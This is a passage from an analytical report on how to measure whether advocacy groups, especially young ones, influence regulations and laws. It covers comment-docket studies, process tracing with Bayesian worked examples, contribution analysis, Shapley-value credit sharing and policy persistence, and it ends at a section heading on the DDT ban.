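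The law encourages agencies to discuss comments they reject. Courts have long expected agencies to respond to comments, and about a decade ago the Supreme Court recast this expectation as a procedural duty (Levin 2025). An agency that ignores a serious objection risks having a court strike down its rule, and it can reduce that risk by discussing the objection before rejecting it. At Love's average rate, about ten of a group's 30 citations would come with a change to the rule, and other commenters may have asked for the same ten changes.

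### Mass comment campaigns and net neutrality

Advocacy groups often ask their supporters to send an agency the same letter. Balla, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Lost in the Flood?*, studied more than 1,000 of these campaigns during EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2016. The EPA responded to the vast majority of them, but its rules seldom matched what the campaigns wanted. The rules generally did not match the requests in other comments either, but they matched the campaigns' requests even less often.

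This isn't surprising, because copies of the same letter add no new argument or evidence. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while organized interests sent enormous submissions that seemed designed for later lawsuits.

In the *Conclusion* to the work that includes his environmental justice study, Judge-Lord writes that campaigns are most likely to affect rules indirectly, by attracting members of Congress, and that coalitions with more members of Congress on their side win more often. Members may also pick issues that are already prominent, so some of this relationship could exist without the campaigns.

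Agencies sometimes encourage the comments they receive. Reason cites a *New York Times* report that EPA officials under President Obama encouraged interest groups to flood the agency with messages supporting one of its rules. If the final rule then matches the comments, the agency may have influenced the groups more than they influenced it.

The largest campaigns on technology concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed rules that might have let providers charge websites for faster delivery. It received nearly four million comments, most of them in favor of stronger protection. Fight for the Future, then three years old, was one of the organizers. In February 2015 the FCC adopted much stronger rules than it had proposed.

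The final rule was much closer than the proposal to what a new organization and its allies wanted, but their campaign may not have caused the change. President Obama had publicly asked for the stronger rules in November 2014, and the FCC had a Democratic majority. The campaign may have helped persuade Obama, but the comment file can't show whether it did.

In 2017 a new Republican majority proposed to repeal the rules, and the FCC received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments in favor of repeal, many in the names of real people who had not consented. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used software to submit more than 7 million comments under invented names. Ryan Singel at Stanford examined some 800,000 comments that were not form letters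 and found that 99.7 percent opposed repeal, but the FCC still repealed the rules.

Excluding fakes and form letters, public comments leaned the same way in both years, but the outcomes were opposite. Which party controlled the FCC better explains both outcomes. But Wagner and colleagues (2021), whose research covers a set of FCC rulemakings, conclude that deliberation between agencies and participants is extensive and influences rules. A detailed filing on an obscure technical rule may well influence the outcome more than a million signatures on a famous one.

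### Environmental justice in 40 agencies

Judge-Lord's main study examines whether a whole movement, environmental justice, can change what agencies write. Environmental justice is the concern that some communities, often poor or nonwhite, suffer more than their share of pollution and other environmental harm. In 1994, President Clinton ordered all federal agencies to consider it, yet about 90 percent of their rules never mention it. The phrase has few synonyms, so software can track it from comments into rules.

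The study covers about 25,000 policy processes in 40 agencies from 1993 to 2020. Among rules whose first draft did not mention environmental justice, agencies added the phrase to 33 percent when a commenter had raised it and to 4 percent when nobody had. At the EPA, the figures were 52 and 10 percent. The gap remained when comparing rules from the same agency and presidency, and it was larger at agencies that already addressed environmental justice often.

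Agencies were also more likely to add the phrase when 100 different comments raised it than when one did. If the draft already discussed environmental justice, however, agencies changed that discussion less when the total number of comments was large. Judge-Lord suggests that agencies expect scrutiny of prominent rules and settle their position before they publish the draft.

Groups choose which rules to comment on, and they naturally raise environmental justice where it is most relevant. Agency lawyers might have noticed on their own that some of these drafts omitted it. The text agencies added was also often trivial. When Earthjustice and several California groups complained that the EPA had ignored environmental justice in approving the state's dust rules, the agency replied that it had "briefly addressed" the issue, although it had not. It then added a generic section and did not change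 the policy.

The hand-coded sample shows a similar pattern. Environmental groups got the changes they wanted 18 percent of the time overall, but 14 percent of the time when their comments mentioned environmental justice. Tribes and local environmental justice groups never got the changes they wanted when their comments mentioned it. Law firms were the exception, succeeding 50 percent of the time when they mentioned it, compared with 25 percent overall.

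The EPA responded more substantially to comments during a long fight over mercury from power plants. In its first notice, in December 2000, the agency considered only effects on the general population. Alaska Community Action on Toxics then commented that Alaska Natives could be eating far more contaminated food than the agency assumed. After hundreds of thousands of comments and pressure from tribal governments, the EPA recognized in a revised proposal that Native Americans and some other groups eat more fish and may be at greater risk. The 2011 proposal had five pages on vulnerable populations.

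Judge-Lord argues that activists are the best explanation, because the Clinton administration left environmental justice out and the less sympathetic Bush administration put it in. This argument is fairly persuasive for the first addition but weaker for the longer analysis of 2011, because Obama's EPA had already made the issue a priority by then.

### When a nonprofit comments after a corporate grant

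An agency may give extra weight to a nonprofit that agrees with a company because it assumes the two are independent. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption by combining comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations by the foundations of large American companies.

In the year after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule that the company also commented on. The comparison follows each pair over time, so it accounts for companies and nonprofits that are always interested in the same issues. The increase is relative, so a nonprofit with a 2 percent chance of commenting alongside a donor would go to about 3.5 percent. Still, recent grantees commented alongside the average company on about a tenth of its comments.

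Bertrand and colleagues next compared the wording of the comments. Comments by recent grantees resembled the donor's comment more closely than other nonprofits' comments did, and the resemblance was greatest in the year after a donation. They also checked that grantees and donors were not using similar words to take opposite positions.

Finally, they compared companies' comments with the agency's explanation of the final rule. When a recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the agency's discussion was closer to the donor's comment than to those of other companies, and the agency was more likely to cite the donor by name. This shows that the agency gave the donor more attention, but given Love's findings, that attention may not have changed the rule. A company might also put more work into its comments on the rules it cares about most and rally its grantees on those same rules.

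Bertrand and colleagues offer two interpretations. In the first, which they call "comments-for-sale", some nonprofits change what they tell regulators in exchange for money. Their examples include an association of children's dentists that had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. Around the time of a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation, it began to describe the evidence as "unclear".

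The second reading is "comments facilitation", in which a company donates to nonprofits that already agree with it to help them comment, without changing anyone's mind. Bertrand and colleagues consider this possible, but say the company would have to donate just when the nonprofit's views happened to match its own. This is because the comments of the same company and nonprofit are more alike just after a donation than at other times, even within a narrow set of issues.

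Even if the second reading is right, regulators who don't know about the grant may mistake the nonprofit for an independent voice, when it would have stayed silent without the money. In leaked documents on Monsanto's funding of advocates for its weedkiller Roundup, an executive wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background".

These results make it harder to assign credit to a new organization with a corporate funder. If the group's comment helped the company's position prevail, some of the credit belongs to the company, which might otherwise have found another grantee. Bertrand and colleagues did not compare young nonprofits with old ones, and they tracked only corporate foundations, so their figures can't be applied to groups funded mainly by individuals.

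### Evidence in federal AI dockets

Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on AI policy from 40 federal dockets, the public files that agencies keep on proposed rules and requests for information. After removing short comments, form letters and other material, they had 2,664 left. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and then compared types of commenter.

Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments to agencies than any other kind of organization. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a civil society comment of the same length had about nine. Civil society organizations cited more than three times as many research articles as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many. Trade associations cited at least as many laws and government documents as civil society organizations did, so companies may be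 leaving the formal arguments to the associations that represent them.

A comment can cite a lot of evidence without broadening the debate if much of that evidence comes from the commenter's own organization. Of all such self-citations, 55 percent came from just 38 commenters, and 13 of the 38 were civil society groups. An official who reads one of these groups' comments may be getting a summary of its earlier reports.

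A count of citations also misses companies' first-hand knowledge. A developer can describe how its own models behave, or what a test would cost, without citing anything. It may be the only source of that information, and an official could find it more useful than many cited papers.

Tran and colleagues don't know whether any of the citations affected regulators. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is no final text to compare with the requests. A two-year-old AI group can truthfully say that it supplied an agency with more research than a large company did. To claim influence, it would need to show that the research changed what officials decided.

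### Young organizations as commenters

None of these studies separates new organizations from old ones, so the evidence on young commenters is indirect. Grossmann comes closest to a test, finding that older organizations appeared considerably more often in agency rules and decisions. Judge-Lord's data fit that pattern. The five organizations that raised environmental justice on the most rules were the Center for Biological Diversity, the Sierra Club, Earthjustice, the Center for Food Safety and the Natural Resources Defense Council. The youngest began in 1997. Bold Nebraska, which began in 2010, raised the issue on two rules, compared with 53 for the Center for Biological Diversity.

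Experience probably explains part of the gap. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) describe a "steep learning curve" in lobbying agencies, and argue that groups that employ former agency officials as lobbyists do exceptionally well because they have inside knowledge and connections. A new group can hire such people in its first year if it can afford them.

A new group can also comment jointly with other organizations. In *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Grossmann summarizes research by Dwidar in which agencies changed rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organizations. A new group may have more influence this way, though it will be harder to tell how much it contributed to the result.

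Obscure rules may offer a better opportunity for influence. According to Rossi and Stack (2023), many rulemakings receive no comments from individual citizens or groups representing the public. If a three-year-old organization is the only one to ask for a change, and the agency makes that change and gives the organization's reasons, the evidence of its influence is much stronger than in a docket with 500 similar requests.

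### What happens outside the comment period

Suppose the privacy group in the earlier example had met officials before the proposal and persuaded them to put 15 days in it, and the final rule kept that number. A coder would find no change and conclude that the group had achieved nothing.

In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2012) used a survey of early participants to study off-the-record contacts between lobbyists and regulators before an agency proposes a rule. The contacts appeared to shape proposals and to keep some subjects off the agency's agenda. In related work on 36 Department of Transportation rules, organizations that commented early seemed to influence the proposals, although Yackee calls the evidence suggestive.

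Lobbyists get another chance to influence a rule after the comment period, when the White House reviews significant rules. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that lobbying was associated with changes to them. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied. Among rules lobbied at this stage, an average of 18 percent of the content changed during the review. A researcher who compares only the proposal and the final rule could wrongly credit those changes to commenters.

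Agencies issue some rules without first taking public comment. The law allows this in narrow exceptions, which the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes, and critics accuse the administration of misusing one of them to speed up deregulation. The first broad US controls on exports of advanced AI chips, in 2022, also took effect before the public could comment. If a few phone calls persuade an agency to abandon a rule before proposing it, there is no docket to search for evidence of that influence.

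## How to assign credit for a single law or rule

A donor who has funded a new group usually wants to know whether it changed a particular law. Averages across many laws can't show this, and evaluators can't observe what would have happened without the group. They therefore work out what evidence each possible explanation of the law would have left, then look for it.

Suppose a state has just passed a law requiring data brokers to register. A three-year-old privacy group claims to have been decisive, meaning that the law would not have passed that session without the group. The main rival explanation is that a newly elected attorney general wanted the law and would have found a draft elsewhere.

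### Four tests

Political scientists call this method process tracing. In *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, Bennett advises researchers to list every plausible explanation and ask, for each, who would have told what to whom, and when, if it were true. A common mistake is to examine an organization's own account in depth and competing accounts only briefly.

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, distinguishes four tests by what an explanation gains from passing and loses from failing:

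- A straw in the wind makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. For example, the attorney general mentions the group's report in a speech, which she might have done even if the law didn't depend on the group.
- A hoop test can eliminate an explanation but does little to confirm it. If the sponsor built her bill on the group's draft, she must have received the draft before she filed the bill.
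- A smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, but its absence proves little. An example is an email in which the sponsor tells a colleague that she will give up unless the group writes the bill for her. Few sponsors would put that in writing, even if it were true.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. The sponsor's complete files might do this if they recorded every draft and every offer of help she received. Single tests this strong are rare in politics.

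The strength of a test depends on the researcher's assumptions. If the group first met the sponsor a month after she filed the bill, its claim to have shaped the bill seems to fail the hoop test. But the claim could still be true if an ally had given her the group's draft before she filed.

*Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (Beach and Raimondo, 2025) uses plainer terms for evidence, dividing it into what a researcher would "need to find" and what she would "love to find". It describes an evaluation of whether World Bank research had shaped reforms in a middle-income country. The evaluators needed to find at least some overlap between the Bank's ideas and the reforms. They would have loved to find the Bank's wording in the final reform document, provided the Bank wrote it first and nobody else had proposed anything similar. Despite many attempts, the evaluators could not interview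 the national officials involved. A small nonprofit's evaluator is likely to have the same trouble reaching officials.

Evidence can also fit a group's story without showing the direction of cause. Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy*, traced how one group tried to influence a Tennessee school voucher bill. The group gave information to the governor's task force, the task force used it in its report, and the governor drew on the report to develop his bill. Rogers and Goldrick-Rab (2015), in *Review of Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy*, point out that a governor with political ties to a group may ask it for information. The information in the report would then be a result of the group's influence, not the source of it.

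### Turning evidence into a probability

Process tracing uses the logic of Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose an evaluator, before looking at the evidence on the data-broker law, puts the chance that the group was decisive at 20 percent. She then obtains a leaked early draft of the bill, and its unusual clauses match a private memo the group had sent the sponsor.

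She would expect such a match 60 percent of the time if the group was decisive. If it wasn't, she would expect one 15 percent of the time, because a sponsor with several drafts available may still copy the most convenient one. With $D$ for "the group was decisive" and $E$ for the match, the theorem gives

$$P(D \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(E \mid D)\,P(D) + P(E \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.8} = 0.5$$

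In a hypothetical set of 100 similar laws, the group was decisive for 20, and 12 of those have a matching draft. Another 12 matches are among the 80 laws for which it was not decisive. The group was therefore decisive for half of the 24 laws with a matching draft.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of 60 to 15, which Bennett calls the likelihood ratio. A match that was 6 percent likely if the group was decisive and 1.5 percent likely if it wasn't would also raise the probability to 50 percent.

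The same calculation shows how the four tests differ. The percentages in the middle columns are invented, and each row starts again from 20 percent.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the group was decisive | Chance if it was not | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention in a speech (straw in the wind) | 50% | 35% | 26% | 16% |
| Sponsor had the group's draft before filing (hoop) | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
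| Leaked draft that matches the memo | 60% | 15% | 50% | 11% |
| Email saying she will give up without the group (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 83% | 17% |
| Complete files showing no other source of help (doubly decisive) | 95% | 2% | 92% | 1% |

The leaked draft falls somewhere between a straw in the wind and a smoking gun, as a lot of real evidence does.

Some evidence that a group cites as an achievement should lower the probability that the group was decisive. Suppose 40 legislators signed on to the data-broker bill in its first week. Such broad early support is more likely for a bill that would have passed anyway. If the evaluator expects such support 30 percent of the time when the group was decisive and 60 percent when it wasn't, the probability drops from 20 to 11 percent.

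Several weak clues can add up to a strong case. Five clues that are each 1.5 times as likely if the group was decisive as if it was not would together raise the probability that it was decisive from 20 to about 65 percent. This calculation holds only if the clues are independent. Two staff members who tell the same story may have agreed on it beforehand, in which case their accounts are worth little more than one.

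An evaluator also has to ask how the evidence was selected. A match is weaker evidence if the group wrote five different memos and showed her only the one that matched. If each memo had a 15 percent chance of matching even when the group was not decisive, the chance that at least one of the five would match is 56 percent. The match then raises the probability that the group was decisive to 31 percent at most.

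### Where the starting probability comes from

The initial 20 percent, called the prior, is the easiest number to challenge. Bennett suggests giving every explanation an equal chance when there is little other information, asking several people for estimates, or repeating the calculation with different priors. In the random sample of Washington lobbying issues described earlier, each side had about ten advocates. If exactly one of a side's ten advocates was decisive and nothing distinguished them beforehand, each would start at 10 percent, and the leaked draft would raise the group's probability to 31 percent. A prior of 40 percent would rise to 73 percent. A good evaluation should probably report that whole range, because the 50 percent figure depends mostly on the prior.

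Bennett thinks it is impractical to put numbers on every piece of evidence, and he knew of few studies that had tried. He recommends doing it for the one or two most important pieces, so that people who disagree can see whether they disagree about the prior or the evidence. He also thinks evaluators should never be 100 percent confident, because the true explanation may be one nobody has thought of.

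### From a probability to years

Even a decisive group may only have brought a law forward. If the data-broker law would otherwise have come five years later, and there is a 50 percent chance that the group was decisive, the expected acceleration is

$$0.5 \times 5 \text{ years} = 2.5 \text{ years}$$

The group either brought the law forward by five years or had no effect on its timing. With even odds, the expected gain is 2.5 years, which is the right figure for a donor who funds many such groups and cares about their total effect.

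The five years are usually harder to estimate than the 50 percent. Memos and emails may show who wrote a bill, but nobody keeps a record of when the legislature would otherwise have acted. An evaluator can look at how long similar states without such a group took, how often earlier versions of the bill had failed, and whether the sponsor was about to leave office.

The average also hides some unlikely but important possibilities. Suppose that if the group was decisive, there is a 90 percent chance that the law would have come five years later without it and a 10 percent chance that the law would never have come. If the register will last 30 years, the expected gain from a decisive group is 7.5 years (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30). With a 50 percent chance that the group was decisive, its expected effect rises from 2.5 to 3.75 years.

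A new group could make credit easier to assign by writing down, before the legislative session starts, when it thinks the law would pass without its help and what evidence would show that it had made a difference. Bennett thinks program evaluators have an advantage over social scientists because they can choose such evidence in advance, while social scientists usually have to devise their tests and gather their evidence after the event. But staff may then aim for the evidence instead of the law. For example, a group that promises to get its wording into the bill may settle for wording that changes nothing.

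### Contribution analysis

Most evaluators of advocacy don't calculate probabilities. Many use contribution analysis, which asks whether an organization plausibly contributed to a result that had many causes. Kane, Levine and colleagues, in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, divide it into six steps:

1. Choose a specific question about cause and effect.
2. Set out how the organization's work was supposed to lead to the result, and what else could explain it.
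3. Gather the evidence that already exists.
4. Write a first account of the organization's contribution, including the challenges to it.
5. Look for more evidence where the account is weakest.
6. Revise the account.

They add a seventh step, in which the organization uses the findings to improve its work.

For the data-broker group, the evaluator might begin with the group's staff and files, and find that the case for its influence depends on one unsupported claim, that the sponsor had no other draft. She would then interview the sponsor, the committee's staff and the older privacy groups about that claim, which is a sensible use of a small budget. Interviewing policymakers carries some risk, though. In their presentation *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, Kane and Levine (2018) advise evaluators to consider first whether the questions could harm the campaign.

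Their presentation includes a real example, the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network (MFAN), a coalition that began in mid-2008 to press for reform of US foreign aid. In 2010 President Obama signed PPD-6, a directive on global development. The evaluators asked separately how much MFAN had contributed to the directive being issued, to its content, and to the changes that followed. Separating these questions is useful because a two-year-old coalition could have had little effect on whether Obama issued a directive and still have changed what it contained.

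According to MFAN's own summary of the evaluation (Ingran, San Martin and Veillette 2017), the main finding was that the coalition's advocacy had helped bring reform principles into the mainstream of the foreign aid debate. This is a much weaker claim than saying that PPD-6 would not have existed without MFAN.

That caution is typical of contribution analysis. Hopkins writes in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* that the method aims to develop a credible account of an organization's role from evidence, not to prove that role. But "contributed" can cover almost anything. The privacy group contributed to the law if it was one of ten that testified, and also if the law would not have passed without it. A donor choosing between two groups needs to know which of these is closer to the truth, so contribution analysis is most useful when it ends with an estimate of what would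 have happened without the group.

### Rating a group that does not exist

Another approach is to ask officials how much influence each group had. Surveys of influence usually produce a ranking, but the top group may have had very little influence if the others had even less. Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy*, tried to solve this problem by adding an invented group to the list, like the placebo in a drug trial. Since the invented group had no influence, its average score is treated as zero, and a real group's influence is measured as the difference between its score and that average.

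The survey was first used on a 2012 Louisiana law that expanded school vouchers. Legislators and political insiders scored the invented group well above the bottom of the scale. Three groups with heavy foundation funding scored higher, but below the state's main business lobby. Governor Bobby Jindal had made the law a priority, and a local political scientist remarked, "There's really just one political actor in Louisiana—the governor." The respondents may simply have been ranking his helpers.

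The 2015 study added a charter school law in North Carolina and the Tennessee voucher bill, which failed. In those two states, the scale ran from 1 (no influence) to 7 (major influence). The invented group, Road to Educational Achievement, averaged 2.26 across all three states. Without that comparison, a real group that scored 2.3 would have seemed to have some influence.

Groups that favored school choice scored 2.25 points above the invented group, and their opponents scored 1.15 points above it. The opponents' scores followed the outcomes closely. They were about half a point above the invented group in the two states where the bills passed, but more than two points above it in Tennessee. Whitehurst and colleagues take this as a sign that the survey works, because winners should be more influential than losers. But respondents may have inferred influence from the result. If so, a group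 that supported a bill certain to pass would look influential whatever it did.

Rogers and Goldrick-Rab object that the survey measures perceived rather than actual influence. They also complain that the researchers never reported how many respondents correctly gave the invented group the lowest score. Only about a third of the people surveyed replied, and the rate among legislators was roughly a fifth. The insiders included lobbyists and leaders of advocacy groups.

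Officials may also score a real group above one they have never heard of because they recognize its name, even if it did nothing on the bill. A better baseline for zero influence might be a well-known organization that stayed out of the debate. Name recognition could instead lead officials to underrate a new group, since they may barely remember the name of the nonprofit whose draft they used.

The survey can still be short, since a version that takes a few minutes gave almost the same ranking in Louisiana as one that took twenty. It can also show that a group's claim is implausible. If legislators who worked on the data-broker law rate the privacy group no higher than an invented one, the group would need to explain that result, although it might have worked entirely through the sponsor. Whitehurst and colleagues recognize that a group that concentrates on one key legislator could look powerless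 in the survey.

### Whether single projects can be evaluated at all

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy writer Mark Schmitt argued in 2011 that evaluating single advocacy projects is almost impossible. They compared the US campaigns for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions, which both ended in 2010. Advocates in both campaigns had worked with great skill for many years and spent large sums. Congress passed the health care law, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think luck may have been the main reason for the different outcomes.

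They also doubt that evaluators can learn which tactics work, because opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once an effective way to show public support, but it became nearly useless when everybody did it. Interim goals can also mislead evaluators, because a small early law may satisfy politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or alert the opposition.

Teles and Schmitt recommend that donors make many different bets and judge them as a whole over the longest period possible. They also recommend that donors evaluate advocates instead of acts of advocacy, by asking whether an organization can understand the politics of its issue and adapt. They consider this evaluation a craft that depends on knowing whom to trust and resembles an intelligence analyst's work more than a science.

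Evaluators who replied in the same Stanford Social Innovation Review accepted much of this, including that advocacy is different and hard to evaluate, but said their field has other methods besides randomized trials. They help clients state their assumptions about how change will happen and then check which ones were wrong. Coffman also writes in *Week 9* that there are credible ways to examine impact besides experiments, such as process tracing. Oxfam Great Britain picked about eight of its campaigns at random each year and had an outside evaluator trace their effects. Random selection stops an organization from submitting only its successes.

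The argument against evaluating single projects is convincing about prediction, because one victory is weak evidence that the same tactic will work next time. It is less convincing about the past, since some laws leave good evidence, though others leave almost none. For example, a few interviews might establish whether the sponsor of the data-broker bill had another usable draft.

Judging advocates doesn't avoid the problem either. A donor who calls an organization skillful must be relying on something it did, and a three-year-old group has done very little. Judging a whole set of grants helps more, but only by averaging out luck. Suppose a donor's evaluator gives each of 20 groups a 20 percent chance of having been decisive. The donor can then expect about four real successes, without knowing which they were. If the evaluator's estimates are twice as high as they should be, the donor should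 expect only about two, and adding more groups to the set will not reveal the mistake.

### When several groups deserve the credit

The discussion so far has treated the privacy group as either decisive or not, as though it had acted alone. According to the *2019 Addendum* to Collier's article, later work on process tracing recognizes that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. In the World Bank case, the evaluators first treated the Bank's own talks with officials and its work with a local think tank as rival explanations, but interviews convinced them that the two had reinforced each other.

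Suppose the data-broker bill needed both the privacy group's draft and a consumer group's campaign to pass. The counterfactual rule gives each group 100 percent of the credit, because the bill would have failed without that group's contribution. The total is 200 percent because counterfactual effects are not shares of a whole.

Now suppose the bill needs a particular legislator and a draft from either group, and both groups supply a draft. Without the privacy group, the legislator would have used the consumer group's draft, so the privacy group's counterfactual effect is zero. By the same reasoning, the consumer group's effect is also zero. The legislator gets 100 percent of the credit. But the bill would have failed if neither group had supplied a draft, so it seems odd to say that they did nothing.

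Shapley values, which the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divide the credit so that it adds up to 100 percent. Imagine that the participants arrive one at a time in a random order. Whoever's arrival makes the law possible gets all the credit for that order, and each participant's share is the average across all the orders. With a legislator and two groups there are six:

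| Order of arrival | Who makes the law possible |
|---|---|
| Privacy group, consumer group, legislator | Legislator |
| Consumer group, privacy group, legislator | Legislator |
| Privacy group, legislator, consumer group | Legislator |
| Consumer group, legislator, privacy group | Legislator |
| Legislator, privacy group, consumer group | Privacy group |
| Legislator, consumer group, privacy group | Consumer group |

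The legislator's arrival makes the law possible in four of the six orders, so the legislator gets 2/3 of the credit and each group gets 1/6. In the earlier case, where the bill needed both groups, the last group to arrive makes the law possible. Each group is last in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

The counterfactual rule measures what would have been lost without a particular group. A donor deciding whether to fund one group should use this rule, while accounting for how the other groups would respond. Shapley values divide the credit among all the participants, which is useful when several donors want to add up their achievements without counting the same law twice. They are a poor guide to where the next dollar should go, because the privacy group would get 1/6 of the credit for a law that would have passed without it.

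Shapley values also depend on who counts as a participant, even when the law stays the same. If a third group offers a similar draft, the legislator's share rises to 3/4 and each group's falls to 1/12. If the two original groups merge instead, their combined share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

A second group may still have been a good investment when it was funded, even if its counterfactual effect turns out to be zero. Suppose each group independently has a 70 percent chance of producing a usable draft in time. A legislator then has a 70 percent chance of getting a draft with one group and a 91 percent chance with two. The second group adds 21 percentage points, even though in most cases removing either group alone would not have changed whether she got a draft.

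### What funders ask about young groups

Funders that make such estimates need testimony from people who saw the decision being made, and most of those people have a reason to slant their accounts. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, ranks witnesses by what they know and what they stand to gain. It gives the most weight to well-informed people with a reason to play down the policy group's role, such as a rival organization. Well-informed people with no reason to mislead, such as civil servants who worked on the policy, rank second. The group's campaign partners rank lower, and people with little knowledge of its role rank lowest.

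This order is sensible, but officials are hard to place in it because, as Hopkins writes, some avoid crediting outsiders when they explain their decisions, and others flatter a group whose support they want. For the data-broker law, an older privacy group that admits it had no draft ready would be a better witness than a sponsor who thanks everyone at the signing ceremony.

The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which began in 2020, produced evidence of this kind in its first campaign. It tested paints on sale in Malawi, found high levels of lead in many of them, and took the results to the country's standards agency, which agreed to monitor lead in paint. A natural way to measure the project's effect is to estimate how much sooner Malawi acted because of it. Many countries have adopted limits on lead in paint, with encouragement from United Nations agencies, so Malawi might well have acted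 later without the project. The estimate must also account for enforcement, because a limit protects children only if paint makers comply with it.

The Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention, which began at the University of Edinburgh in 2016, helps governments identify and ban the pesticides that cause the most deaths by suicide. The charity evaluator GiveWell recommended a grant to it in 2017. There is good evidence that such bans can save lives, particularly from Sri Lanka, where the suicide rate fell steeply after a series of them. But most of those bans came before the centre existed, so they aren't evidence that it causes other governments to adopt the policy. One of its founders, Michael Eddleston, had studied pesticide poisoning for many years before the centre began, so the new organization started with existing expertise.

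A campaign's cost per death prevented depends on how likely it is that the campaign was decisive. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban prevents 100 deaths a year and would otherwise have come five years later, and that the campaign for it cost $1 million. If there is a 50 percent chance that the campaign was decisive, it prevented an expected 250 deaths, at $4,000 per death. If the chance is 20 percent, it prevented an expected 100, at $10,000 per death. A donor may consider both figures excellent, so more research into who deserves the credit would not change the funding decision. For a data-broker register, whose benefits are smaller and harder to measure, the difference between 20 and 50 percent could easily determine whether the grant was worthwhile.

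### How long a policy lasts

Estimates of how much an organization sped up a law assume that the law would have passed eventually and that the legislature would not have repealed it soon afterward. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied how persistent policies are using more than 800 close referendums in US states since 1900. A proposal that gets 50.5 percent of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49.5 percent, so later differences between narrow winners and narrow losers should mostly be due to the vote.

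He found that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. If states usually repealed narrow winners, or usually adopted narrow losers within a few years, the gap would have closed. But the gap is well short of 100 points, so a fair number of losing proposals must have become law later, or a fair number of winners must have stopped being in force. A gap of 40 points could mean, for example, that 80 percent of the winners and 40 percent of the losers were in force.

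This suggests that five years may be too short a delay to assume for some laws. If the gap stays above 40 points throughout the first 20 years, passing a policy adds an average of at least eight years in which it is in force during that period. With a 50 percent chance that the privacy group was decisive, its expected effect would be at least four years instead of 2.5. Freitas-Groff's evidence suggests that the gap lasts because people stop thinking about an issue once the vote is over, so the result stands whether or not most voters still agree with it.

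Referendums are an imperfect guide to technology policy, because a register that three neighboring states have already adopted is more likely to return after a defeat than most ballot proposals are. Decisions by agencies and presidents are also easier to undo than laws, as the repeal of the net neutrality rules showed. PPD-6, the directive MFAN had worked for, lasted longer, but President Trump wrote in a July 2025 White House memorandum that it "does not accord" with his views on foreign aid. A group that helped obtain the directive could fairly claim credit for some of the years between 2010 and 2025, but not for a permanent change.

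## Case histories from environmental policy

Historians who study a law closely can draw on drafts, letters and interviews, and they credit outside organizations much more often than the statistical studies do. In *Interest group influence on US policy change* (2012), Grossmann combined historians' judgments from 268 histories of US domestic policy from 1945 to 2004. The historians describe 790 significant enactments, mostly landmark laws, and credit interest groups with a role in 385 of them (49 percent).

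### Whom historians credit

Grossmann writes in Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* that the histories mention interest groups more often than public opinion, research, the media or the courts. They usually credit advocacy groups more often than businesses, although businesses have far more lobbyists. They credit advocacy groups most in environmental policy, civil rights and housing, but credit business more often in technology policy.

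Most of the credit is for general support and lobbying. Nearly 300 groups got credit for at least one change, but fewer than a tenth got credit for three or more, according to Grossmann's other article for the Sunlight Foundation. Those with the most credit were large, long-established organizations such as the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US labor unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union. The number of interest groups has grown enormously since the 1960s, but the share of changes credited to them has not. This suggests that many of the newer groups added little, or that they did work an older group would otherwise have got credit for.

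Historians and statisticians can disagree and both be right. If a group drafts a law that another group would have drafted a month later, a historian will describe what the first group did, and a statistician running a regression will find no effect. Regressions can also miss real effects when the data are noisy, as in the study of state think tanks.

But Grossmann's histories cover only policy changes that happened. Suppose four similar proposals failed for every one that passed, and groups lobbied for half of the failures. Even if lobbying made no difference, histories of the successes would mention groups about half the time.

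Historians may also give too much credit to the most visible participants. Advocacy groups publish accounts of their campaigns and readily give interviews, while a civil servant who rewrote the bill may do neither. Nearly all the references to advocacy groups in Grossmann's sources name a particular organization, but some of the sources describe business influence only in general terms. He found no major differences between historians with different training or research methods, but that comparison would not reveal a bias they all share.

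He also points out that their evidence is often strong, such as a key provision that a lobbyist wrote or a policymaker's memory that an endorsement was decisive. Its strength varies a lot from case to case.

### The DDT ban, 1972

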